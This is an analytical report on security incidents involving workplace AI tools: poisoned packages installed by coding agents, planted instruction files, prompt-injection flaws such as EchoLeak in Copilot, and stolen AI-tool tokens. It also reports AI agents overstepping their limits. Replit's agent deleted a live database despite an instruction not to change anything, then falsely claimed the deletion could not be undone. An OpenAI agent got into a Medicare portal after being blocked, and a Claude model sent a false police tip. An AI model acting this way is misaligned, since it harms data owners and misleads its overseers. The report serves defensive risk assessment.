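Tampering and impersonation are the weakest evidence that AI brings a new danger, because attackers put malicious code wherever many developers will install it, and AI tools are now popular. In March 2026, according to Vanderlee and Carrera, North Korean attackers deceived a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million weekly downloads, and added malicious code to it. The malicious versions were available for less than three hours, but Google helped affected customers in at least 13 countries. Axios is an ordinary package for web programs, and no company would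 have put it through an AI risk classification.

Tampering is still worth considering, though, because a company may let a coding agent run commands and use cloud services that it would never open to a minor formatting package. A corrupted agent may therefore give an attacker more access.

Using AI to search for secrets is new, but the Nx maintainers' account doesn't establish that it made the theft larger. The stronger evidence comes from Cline and Cursor, where the tools' normal operation weakened security before any attack. Cline's agent read text from strangers in an environment connected to its release process, and coding agents recorded credentials that ended up with Fireworks. Companies have new reasons to create these weaknesses when an agent can act on written requests and when its records are valuable for training, although a script without AI can also have too much access and an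 ordinary log can also contain a password.

### Agents that install packages

An AI tool can also add a malicious package to a project. None of the four incidents started this way, but Google has reported a case that did. Vanderlee and Carrera describe North Korean attackers who reportedly uploaded malicious packages with cryptocurrency themes. An AI coding agent then helped write a change that added one of these packages to a legitimate cryptocurrency trading project. Vanderlee and Carrera don't report whether anyone lost money.

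In another case, the security company Forever Security reported on 22 October 2026 that it had found a planted file meant to get OpenAI's Codex agent to install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* treats this as separate from the Cursor incident, which happened a week later. The file is good evidence that attackers are trying this route, but it doesn't show how often agents follow such instructions.

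Agents now install so many packages that even a low failure rate matters. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports measurements by Bloom Security, a vendor that monitors AI agents at dozens of organisations. Agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and nearly 350 on a developer's machine, not counting those packages' dependencies.

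The article also gives two to three direct installations a day on developers' machines, or only 60 to 90 a month. It doesn't explain the difference, and its rates for single agents don't account for it either, since five agents at the highest rate of 1.2 packages a day each would install about 180 a month. Bloom sells protection against this kind of risk, and the article appeared in a section for outside contributors, so the numbers are best read as a rough indication of scale.

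Suppose, hypothetically, that one in 100,000 of these installations is malicious. At 350 installations each a month, the Vienna bank's 400 programmers would make 140,000 and could expect one or two malicious ones. At two to three each a day, they could expect one every three or four months. The harm would depend on what each machine could reach. Bloom's own evidence of danger is much weaker. It blocked one customer's agent from installing a package because attackers could have abused a weakness in how its owners published it. A package with such a weakness is not necessarily malicious, and GitHub fixed the underlying problem on 2 October.

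An agent that installs the newest version of software as soon as it needs it is more exposed to malicious releases than a developer who waits, unless the agent's owner has set a delay. The malicious versions of Nx, Cline, axios and the Claude Code extension were all gone within half a day, so waiting a day before installing anything new would have avoided all four. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend a delay of at least 24 hours for npm packages. Some services have begun to impose a delay. Since July 2026, GitHub's automatic update tool, Dependabot, has waited three days before suggesting new versions.

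A language model may also recommend a package that doesn't exist, because it predicts plausible text and can easily produce a plausible package name. Suppose the dental firm's developer asks for a package that formats patient lists, and the assistant makes up a plausible name. Normally the installation fails and she loses a minute. But an attacker could already have published a malicious package under that name, and she would install it.

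The risk therefore depends on more than how often models invent names. An invented name does no damage if nobody has claimed it, or if the developer checks the package before installing it. The North Korean case is weak evidence about invented names, because the attackers had uploaded real packages and Google doesn't suggest that the agent had made up the name. Limiting an agent to an approved list of packages helps a company against both problems, because the agent cannot install a malicious package from outside the list, whether or not the name was invented.

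### Google's warning

In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that attackers were concentrating on AI coding tools. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) summarises Google's argument that companies' rapid adoption of AI has created many new open-source packages to support it. AI assistants have also sped up development, which Google thinks has probably led people to examine outside packages less carefully.

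The main evidence is the activity of one criminal group, which Google calls UNC6780 and others call TeamPCP. The group has compromised packages on npm and two other large public registries, and it often enters through AI software. Its malware hides files in the folders that AI coding assistants use, where developers are unlikely to notice them. The group also steals credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

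SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that in March the group compromised LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models. SANS Internet Storm Center lists Trivy, Checkmarx and Telnyx as other products that Google links to the group. Vanderlee and Carrera had reported in July that Google's investigators saw the group try to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks. This direct evidence from real break-ins supports the claim that criminals deliberately seek out AI tools.

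The claim that developers check packages less carefully when they use AI is weaker. It is plausible, especially given how many packages agents install, but Coker presents it as Google's judgement and reports no measurements from before and after developers adopted AI. Part of the warning is about a different problem, attackers' own use of AI. In one case, a criminal used an AI coding chatbot to help build a system that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. This use of AI makes attacks faster, but it doesn't show that the victim's own AI tools were unsafe. According to SiliconANGLE, Google has not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

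Vanderlee and Carrera cite a count by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, in which the number of malicious open-source packages identified rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and most of the packages may have nothing to do with AI.

Google Cloud reports that software supply chain attacks accounted for 3% of the break-ins to cloud and online business services that its investigators handled in the second half of 2025, compared with 17% for deceptive phone calls and 21% for stolen credentials. The 3% may understate their importance, because a break-in that uses a credential stolen through a malicious package can be counted months later under stolen credentials. The figure also predates most of UNC6780's known campaign and both incidents in which an AI agent helped make the attack possible.

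## How do document summarisers leak confidential information?

A document summariser finds and repeats information, so it can disclose a secret without changing any files. Staff may paste confidential material into an outside AI service, a fault may make the tool ignore a confidentiality label, or text that an outsider wrote may steer the tool. Even a summariser that works as designed can show employees files that nobody meant them to see. In the best-documented cases, data left the organisation only when staff put it into an outside service themselves. Researchers found EchoLeak, the most alarming flaw in a workplace summariser, and there is no evidence that an attacker used it.

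### From question to answer

Suppose a manager at the dental software firm asks the summariser what the company decided about next year's prices. Microsoft describes the steps its 365 Copilot would take to handle such a question, and information can leak at each one.

1. The manager types her question and may paste in some text or attach a file. If the tool is an outside service, everything she enters leaves the company at this point.
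2. The tool searches the emails, chats and documents that she has permission to open, and picks out passages that look relevant. It may find a file that she should never have been able to open, or one that the company had told it to skip.
3. The tool adds these passages to her question and sends everything to a language model. If an outsider wrote one of the passages, the model may wrongly treat it as an instruction, which is prompt injection.
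4. The model writes an answer and the tool displays it. The manager may forward the answer to people who couldn't have opened the original files. If a planted instruction has steered the model, data may also go to the attacker.
5. The tool saves the question and answer in her chat history, which she can delete. Until she does, there is one more copy of any secret they contain.

Many of these tools search by meaning as well as by matching words. Van der Meulen and colleagues explain that the tools can store documents as numerical representations of meaning and retrieve whatever is closest to the question. A question about job cuts could therefore turn up a file that mentions only "restructuring".

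Microsoft has reduced some of these risks. It keeps customers' data inside its own business service, encrypts the data in transit and says it doesn't use prompts or retrieved files to train its underlying models. Users can also use a switch called Work IQ to stop Copilot from referring to their work data. However, none of these measures corrects wrong file permissions, which Microsoft leaves customers to fix.

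### What staff paste into outside services

In early April 2023, Korean media reported that Samsung Electronics employees had entered confidential data into ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot. One employee reportedly uploaded source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting so that the chatbot could write the minutes (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*).

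The engineer may not have broken any rule by using the chatbot. According to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, Samsung had let engineers use ChatGPT to fix problems in source code. On 1 May it banned such tools for work, and later said the ban was temporary.

At the time, OpenAI said it could use what people entered to train its models, and it asked them not to share sensitive information. Samsung had lost control of the data, but Asia News Network's *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* reports that it was unclear whether any of it had reached other users. Gordon mentions no damage beyond the exposure.

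Gordon also doesn't say whether Samsung had put ChatGPT through a risk classification. Judged by purpose alone, writing minutes and repairing code would both fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk list today. The company template's question about sensitive data should have kept ChatGPT out of the lowest tier, but only if whoever filled in the form had thought about what colleagues would paste into ChatGPT.

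In a case from October 2026, Johns Hopkins, an American university and hospital group, alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). This was a real leak, and it did at least organisation-level harm because patients' records lost their confidentiality. The patients were offered credit monitoring, which helps people notice identity fraud, but the offers don't show that a criminal obtained the data.

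The Johns Hopkins leak is weak evidence against low-risk classifications, because the organisation had never approved the tool. It could even support a fast approval route, since an employee who has to wait six months for a safe summariser may use an unsafe one in the meantime. Apparently for this reason, Samsung promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents. Providing an approved tool probably reduces secret use of unapproved ones, but nobody in these accounts measured whether it does.

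Figures on how often staff enter confidential data into AI tools are much less useful than they look. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* cites a report by the security vendor Netskope in which almost a third of workers used AI covertly at work. That figure counts people rather than disclosures, so a worker who secretly asks a chatbot to improve a birthday message counts the same as one who uploads a patient list.

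The estimate depends heavily on the missing number, which is the share of users who paste in confidential material. If 30% of the Vienna bank's 400 programmers secretly use outside tools, that is 120 people. If one in 20 of them pastes in something confidential each month, the bank has 72 disclosures a year, compared with about seven if the share is one in 200.

### Files that were open but hard to find

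A summariser can expose secrets inside a company when files are over-shared, meaning that too many employees have permission to open them. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, lists the usual causes: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups whose access nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls over-sharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

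The joke in John's title is a fictional sketch in which an employee asks Copilot to help with her goals for the next quarter, and Copilot finds a confidential restructuring file and advises her to plan for losing her job. But Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John that his firm had seen many cases of AI agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Bargury gave no count, and Zenity sells software that monitors agents.

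His explanation is more useful than his estimate. He argues that companies built their permission systems for humans and assumed that the effort of finding files would deter curious employees. A salary file in a badly named folder on a forgotten site was fairly safe, even if everyone in the company had permission to open it, because finding it would have taken hours.

Suppose an employee can open 100,000 files, 20 of which she shouldn't see. If she opened 50 files a week at random, she would come across one of the 20 about every two years. A summariser may find one the first time she asks about that file's subject.

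This exaggerates the change, since people don't open files at random and an ordinary search box could already find a file if someone guessed the right words. But a summariser can find the file without those words, and can produce it for someone who wasn't looking for it, like the employee in the sketch.

The evidence from outside the security industry is mostly qualitative. For example, van der Meulen and colleagues held interviews at 41 organisations in the first half of 2025, and these support the idea that over-sharing is a problem at some companies. The interviews don't show how often over-sharing leads to a disclosure. The interviewees also sat on a research advisory board about data, so their companies may manage files better than most.

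Clive Flashman, of the charity Patient Safety Learning, published a first-person account by a manager in the NHS, the UK's public health service. When the manager opened Copilot for the first time, it showed personnel folders, meeting notes and files containing sensitive patient information. The manager panicked and closed Copilot. Flashman replied that nothing was leaving Microsoft's cloud and that Copilot shouldn't have changed who could see which files.

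He was probably right, and this may not have been over-sharing, since a patient safety manager has good reasons to open complaints and incident reports. More worryingly, the manager's own information governance team answered that no patient or staff data should ever be included in Copilot. The tool could already search files full of such data, whether or not anyone typed any in.

NHS England says that the systems that hold people's health records do not use Microsoft 365, but that Copilot may use emails about patients, spreadsheets of people receiving care, and hospital consultants' letters. A reviewer who considered only what staff type into the tool would wrongly write "no sensitive data" on a classification form.

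A vendor's survey suggests that many companies have noticed the problem. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two-thirds of organisations surveyed by CoreView had delayed or cancelled Copilot. Of those, 73% gave the fear of surfacing internal confidential information as a reason, which is about half of the whole sample. CoreView stands to gain from this worry, and its survey did not measure actual leaks. Still, if roughly half of companies held back Copilot for this reason, their security leaders can see the danger, whatever risk class an AI committee might have given the tool.

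A summariser makes it more likely that somebody sees a confidential file, so it is one of the causes of any harm that follows. CoreView's chief executive says that the risk was always there and that AI has made it visible, but this is true only of the file permissions.

### When a confidentiality label stops working

A company that can't repair ten years of permissions at once can label its sensitive emails and documents as confidential, then set a policy for Copilot to skip them. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) tests such a policy. The writer sent a message about an imaginary project, labelled it confidential and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content.

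In January 2026, however, the policy was failing in the Sent Items and Drafts email folders. Customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails from both. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February and blamed a "code issue".

The Stack reports that Microsoft began sending out a fix within three hours of logging the problem. But this was 13 days after the first reports, and the fix was still reaching the last customers on 19 February. The fault could have started before 21 January, because Microsoft didn't make clear whether that was the date of a faulty update or of the first complaint.

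TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that the NHS flagged the fault internally and that Microsoft had not said how many organisations it affected. Office365ITPros puts the number of paid Copilot seats at 15 million, so the number of organisations affected could be large, though not every customer uses sensitivity labels.

Microsoft's defence is that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Users had written the emails themselves, so Copilot was mostly showing people their own words, which makes the fault much milder than the headlines suggest. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". This is harder to accept, because the policy was meant to keep these emails out of Copilot and didn't.

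The fault could still have caused harm if, for example, a lawyer had asked Copilot to summarise her week and sent the summary to a colleague without noticing that one line came from a confidential email about a takeover. The summary might not have carried the email's confidentiality label. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations or left them. No account of the fault identifies anyone who suffered harm.

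These accounts don't give customers' risk classifications for Copilot either. Judging by its main purpose, Copilot would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk class and into the lowest or second-lowest tier of the company template. A committee might reasonably have chosen the lowest tier because the company had labelled its sensitive email and had set Copilot not to read it, but those settings didn't work for at least two weeks.

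### Text that steers the tool

Unlike the email fault, which needed no attacker, the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) could have let an outsider make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal data without the victim clicking on anything. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, notes that Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and that an attacker could have taken chat histories, documents and files from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* lists its severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

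Microsoft accepted in its advisory that an unauthorised attacker could have disclosed information over a network, and Information Security Buzz reports that the company classed the flaw as critical. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. The score of 9.3 reflects what an attacker could have done and does not depend on whether anyone did it. The Johns Hopkins case has no severity score, although 3,182 patients had their data exposed.

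Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. They couldn't have done much before then because they didn't know about the flaw. A company classifying Copilot's risk in March 2025 couldn't have learned from public documents that researchers had found a way to extract the company's files.

Researchers have continued to find flaws of this general kind in Microsoft's products:

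- SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which the security company Varonis discovered, could have exposed emails and authentication codes. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) records it in June 2026 and says that Microsoft has patched it.
- CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), also from Varonis, was a chain of flaws through which Copilot could leak sensitive data. Microsoft had fixed it by the time of TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* in August 2026.
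- ReLeak is a group of three flaws that Cato AI Labs reported to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) gives the dates of the fixes as 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato has no indication that anyone used the flaws in a real attack.

The authentication codes in the SearchLeak case matter because a code that is still valid may let a thief into another system, while most leaked emails do damage only through what they contain. Mailboxes often hold such codes, along with passwords that colleagues have emailed.

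Willison attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way for data to get out. An email summariser has the first two by design, because it reads private mail and anybody can send an email. Microsoft can make theft much harder by closing the ways out, but it cannot easily remove the first two conditions without making the tool useless. Pixel Magazine describes ReLeak as a development of EchoLeak, as one would expect if David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

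The problem extends beyond Microsoft. By June 2025, Willison had seen related attacks on a dozen products. Copilot probably appears so often in these reports partly because its wide use attracts researchers, so the number of published flaws doesn't show that it is less safe than its competitors.

It is also unclear how reassuring the lack of known victims is. Researchers reported EchoLeak and ReLeak privately, and Microsoft fixed both before the public heard of them, which is how disclosure should work. But a company that would quickly notice deleted files may never notice that someone has copied them. The absence of reported thefts is good evidence against a large wave of attacks ending in public extortion or fraud, but much weaker evidence against attackers quietly reading confidential email.

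## What damage can an assistant do with the access it is given?

A summariser that can only read can leak a secret. An assistant that can also change records, run commands or use the web can do other kinds of damage, and so can anyone who steals its credentials. Coding agents made by Replit and Amazon deleted things that people were using. Thieves copied data from hundreds of companies through the access those companies had given to Drift, an AI chat agent. Thieves also broke into the hosting company Vercel through an employee's AI office tool. Agents run by Anthropic and OpenAI took actions that nobody had asked for on government websites. The thefts did the most harm, although the AI did not misbehave in either.

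### How access grows after approval

Suppose that in January the dental software firm approves an assistant to draft replies to clinics' questions. A member of staff pastes in a question, the assistant suggests an answer, and the person edits and sends it. The committee correctly puts the assistant in the lowest tier. The rest of the year might go like this:

| Month | Change | What the assistant can now do | Who agreed |
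|---|---|---|---|
| January | Approval | Suggest text | The AI committee |
| March | Staff connect it to their email | Read every message in their mailboxes | Each user |
| June | The support team connects it to the customer database | Read and change the records of 300 clinics | The support manager |
| September | An update adds web search and automatic sending | Visit websites, and email clinics without asking | Nobody, because the update switched both on |

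The assistant's purpose is the same in December, but three of the committee's four answers are now wrong. The users are still all staff, but a person no longer makes the final decision, the tool handles sensitive data, and an error could reach every clinic. Nobody did anything obviously foolish. The support manager was comparing the assistant with what it could do in May, and the database connection saved her team an hour a day.

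Staff usually connect an assistant to an email or database service by clicking "Allow". The service then gives the assistant's supplier a token that works without the user's password. The token keeps working until it expires or somebody cancels it, which may be long after the employee has forgotten about the tool. Because the supplier holds the token, an attacker who breaches the supplier can reach the company's data.

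The token often gives the assistant most or all of the user's permissions, though people use only a small part of them. The support manager can delete a clinic's account, but she does so only about twice a year and always phones the clinic first. That call is much of what makes her permission safe, and the assistant can delete the account without making it.

Connections can also create risk in combination. If a tool can read five private sources and send information out in three ways, there are 15 possible routes for private information to leave the company. A fourth way out adds five more routes, although the person who approves it sees only one request. Most of these routes will be harmless, but if the tool's risk classification was fixed before they were added, nobody has a reason to check them.

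### Two agents that deleted too much

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, according to his posts on X, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without his permission.

The agent then told him that the deletion could not be undone. This was false, and he recovered the data, but he might not have done so if he had believed the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones.

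That separation would have prevented the damage. Lemkin's ban on changes was an instruction in a conversation, so it worked only as long as the model followed it. If the agent had been working on a copy, without a credential for the live database, the records would have survived even if it had ignored the ban.

Replit's agent is weak evidence against low-risk classifications. Building a contacts application would presumably fall outside Annex III of the EU AI Act, but an agent that can change live data by itself doesn't fit the lowest tier of the company template. Lemkin was also trying out a product, and no committee had approved it for him.

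In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The newspaper's unnamed sources said Kiro had deleted and recreated the servers and settings on which the service ran.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. An engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the problem.

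The two accounts are compatible. Misconfigured access explains why the deletion was possible, but not why it happened, since an engineer can hold an excessive permission for years without using it. We would need to know how often engineers with the same role delete an environment when working by hand to tell whether Kiro made the interruption more likely. Amazon didn't give that figure. It also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that leaves the AI out.

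Amazon's explanation still supports considering access when classifying a tool. If the engineer's permissions were the cause, a classification based only on Kiro's purpose would have missed it. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion, and a second engineer's approval might have too. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The harm was small because the outage only left a spending report unavailable for thirteen hours, but the same mistake in a payments service would have been serious.

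### When thieves steal a tool's access

Attackers corrupted or imitated some developer tools, but nobody had tampered with Replit's agent or Kiro. With Drift and Context.ai, the attackers wanted the access that customers had given the AI, so they didn't need to touch the AI itself.

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to those companies' Salesforce accounts, where they keep their sales and support records. Drift isn't strictly an internal AI tool, since it talks to the public, but it had the same kind of standing access to internal records that an office assistant does.

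Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. They then searched the data for passwords and keys. Google said it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied data and replaced them all, although it had seen no sign of misuse.

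Support records contain credentials because customers often paste in whatever they think the support team will need. A reviewer who approved Drift's connection would have thought of names, phone numbers and sales notes, but probably not of other companies' keys.

The Drift case is clearly an example of spreading harm and one of the largest confirmed cases involving an AI product, but we can learn very little about AI from it. Drift's model gave nobody a wrong answer, and an ordinary web form with the same token would have been just as useful to the attackers. AI may have encouraged companies to connect more outside products to their records, which would make such thefts more common, but the Drift case doesn't measure that.

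The risk of theft grows with the number of connections. Suppose a company gives 20 suppliers this kind of access, and each has a 1% chance a year of having its tokens stolen. The company then has about an 18% chance of at least one theft a year, even though each supplier looked safe when the company approved it.

Two limits would have reduced the damage. If the tokens had allowed Drift to read contact details but not support records, the attackers could not have read most of the credentials. Companies could also have set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's own internet addresses. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, said that the attackers tried a stolen token on its account and that this restriction kept them out.

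Vercel's case is closer to everyday office work. Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies, and one of its employees used an outside AI tool called Context.ai. According to the security company Trend Micro, malware infected Context.ai in about February 2026, and attackers then used stolen tokens to get into Vercel's internal systems. *Vercel security incident*, auxiliar-ai's summary of the bulletin Vercel published on 19 April, confirms that the attacker used Context.ai to take over the employee's Google work account and continued the attack from that account.

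Vega's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026) notes that the attacker didn't need anyone's consent because Context.ai already had enough permissions. The Vercel employee's decision to connect the tool may have been reasonable when Context.ai was secure. The connection became dangerous when somebody broke into Context.ai, even though the tool's purpose and features hadn't changed.

The attacker reached settings for a limited number of customer projects. These settings can include database passwords and the keys that connect one service to another. Vercel let customers mark settings as "sensitive" for stronger protection. VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* reports that Vercel found no evidence of access to these, and that it told customers to treat the rest as exposed and replace them immediately.

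This is unusually good evidence that limiting access works, because the same attacker was inside the same company and only the secrets with an extra barrier seem to have stayed safe. It isn't conclusive, since the attacker may have accessed those secrets undetected. Customers must also switch the barrier on for each setting, so it protects only those who remember to do so.

Vercel could have reduced the damage earlier by requiring an administrator's approval before staff connected outside applications to their work accounts, and by preventing office accounts from being used to reach customers' settings. An AI committee would presumably have placed Context.ai outside Annex III and in one of the two lowest tiers of the company template, depending on the documents it handled. Neither classification would have prompted anyone to ask what a thief could do with the employee's account.

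The extent of the harm is harder to establish. Vercel later found a small number of other compromised accounts, according to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*. Vercel also found customer accounts that someone had broken into separately, which shouldn't be counted as part of this breach. Vercel suggested that the theft from Context.ai could have affected "its hundreds of users across many organizations". Vega's brief refers instead to hundreds of organisations, a larger claim because several users may work for the same employer. The harm at Vercel was at the organisation level, and it spread to the customers whose keys the attacker could read.

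### Agents on other people's systems

In the thefts, the AI did what its makers intended. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported cases in which an AI acted in ways its makers did not intend and affected someone else's systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

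- running commands on an outside server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that the owner had restricted or charged for
- getting around limits on Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. The company is judging its own models, and its assessment covers only the cases found so far. Outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly at their request.

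One case became public in more detail because Philadelphia police commented on it. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic also sells to businesses, was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude submitted a message saying that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

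Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the instructions for this test, which barred Claude from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They didn't forbid submitting forms. They were probably written with deleted files and unwanted purchases in mind, rather than false witness statements.

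Claude's false tip did no known damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and that investigators never received it. If they had, they might have lost time looking for a witness who didn't exist, with no contact details to go on. The police objected mainly to the delay, which they called "unacceptable", and said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

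Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. The false tip doesn't fit this description well, because the form was open to everyone and Claude had no restriction to work around. Training a model to stop when a site refuses access may not prevent it from filling in an open form.

A limit enforced by software outside the model would have prevented the tip. Claude could have been allowed to read pages but not submit anything, or it could have practised on saved copies of websites. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

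The US government treated the reports more seriously than the phrase "minimal impact" might suggest. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes the administration as taking a more active stance. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems.

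OpenAI's case began with a harmless research question. In the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that OpenAI's research team was using an internal model as an agent to look into public spending on medicine. The statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent got in anyway and read both public and non-public files.

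Documents that the government later released to parliament describe more precisely what the model accessed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's notification to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. According to the notification, the model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access.

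The article also says that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and that, before turning to the portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

Both companies took almost three months to tell the website owners, but the delays came at different stages. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date Anthropic found the false tip in its logs.

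| | False police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the action | 18 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Company found it | 28 September | By 12 August |
| Company notified the owner | 7 October | 10 September |
| Days until the company found it | 72 | At most 54 |
| Days from finding it to notification | 9 | At least 29 |
| Total days | 81 | 83 |

Anthropic was slow to notice but reported fairly quickly. OpenAI noticed sooner, during a review of billions of agent runs, but waited at least four weeks before reporting. It sent its notification to an email address for security tips from the public, where Services Australia saw it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to get from that mailbox to the prime minister's office, so the Australian government was also slow, though much less so than OpenAI.

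Australian ministers judged the conduct serious but its effects small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics and included no individual's medical records. He also said that the system had not been compromised in any way. This is hard to reconcile with the agent having read internal settings and created a file on the server, although Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network.

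Albanese called the incident and the late notification unacceptable. He set up a taskforce, sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and said that the findings would inform Australia's planned AI legislation. On the evidence so far, the harm was not serious by the measure used for the other cases. If the server had held patients' records, the same agent with the same task could have caused a national privacy breach.

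OpenAI hasn't said whether the agent had a risk classification. Research into published health spending would presumably fall outside Annex III, and a reviewer could truthfully have written that the task needed no sensitive data. But as with Cline's bug-sorting agent, the lack of human approval for each step could have kept the agent out of the lowest tier.

An approved list of websites would probably not have helped, because a researcher would want an official statistics portal on it. OpenAI could instead have given the agent saved copies of public pages, which would have made the breach impossible but left the agent with older figures. OpenAI could also have used separate software to end the run after a site had refused several requests. That would have kept live access for ordinary research, and a person could then have decided whether to email Services Australia for the missing numbers.

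## Do ordinary security rules and reviews catch what the AI classification misses?

Besides an AI committee, most organisations have security staff, data-protection duties and some kind of code review. The best defence of purpose-based classes relies on these other checks. It holds that AI risk classes exist to protect people from unfair or unsafe decisions, such as a loan refused because of a biased score, while leaks, break-ins and faulty software are older problems with their own laws and specialists. On this view, the Vienna bank's committee didn't ask which passwords the code assistant could reach because that question belongs to the security team, and asking it twice would only lengthen the backlog.

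Ordinary security rules and reviews catch only part of what the AI classification misses. If they caught all of it, the low-risk label would be incomplete but would not hide any path to high-impact harm. Security rules cover many internal AI tools, and some deal with access directly. But the clearest audit of such a rule found that an agency had mostly not applied it, and automated scanners are weakest on some of the flaws that AI models often write into code.

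### System authorisation in the US government

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), fits the defence well. It does not supersede more general federal policies, and it covers only the functions of a system that rely on AI, leaving the rest to other rules. A federal code assistant that isn't high-impact must therefore still meet the government's ordinary security requirements.

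The main requirement is an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official allows a system to run and accepts the risk. Federal law requires agencies to assess the harm that could follow if someone gained unauthorised access to their information or destroyed it. This harm is very close to what the high-impact test leaves out. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the memorandum also gave agencies 270 days to update their security policies where necessary, including those on authorisation.

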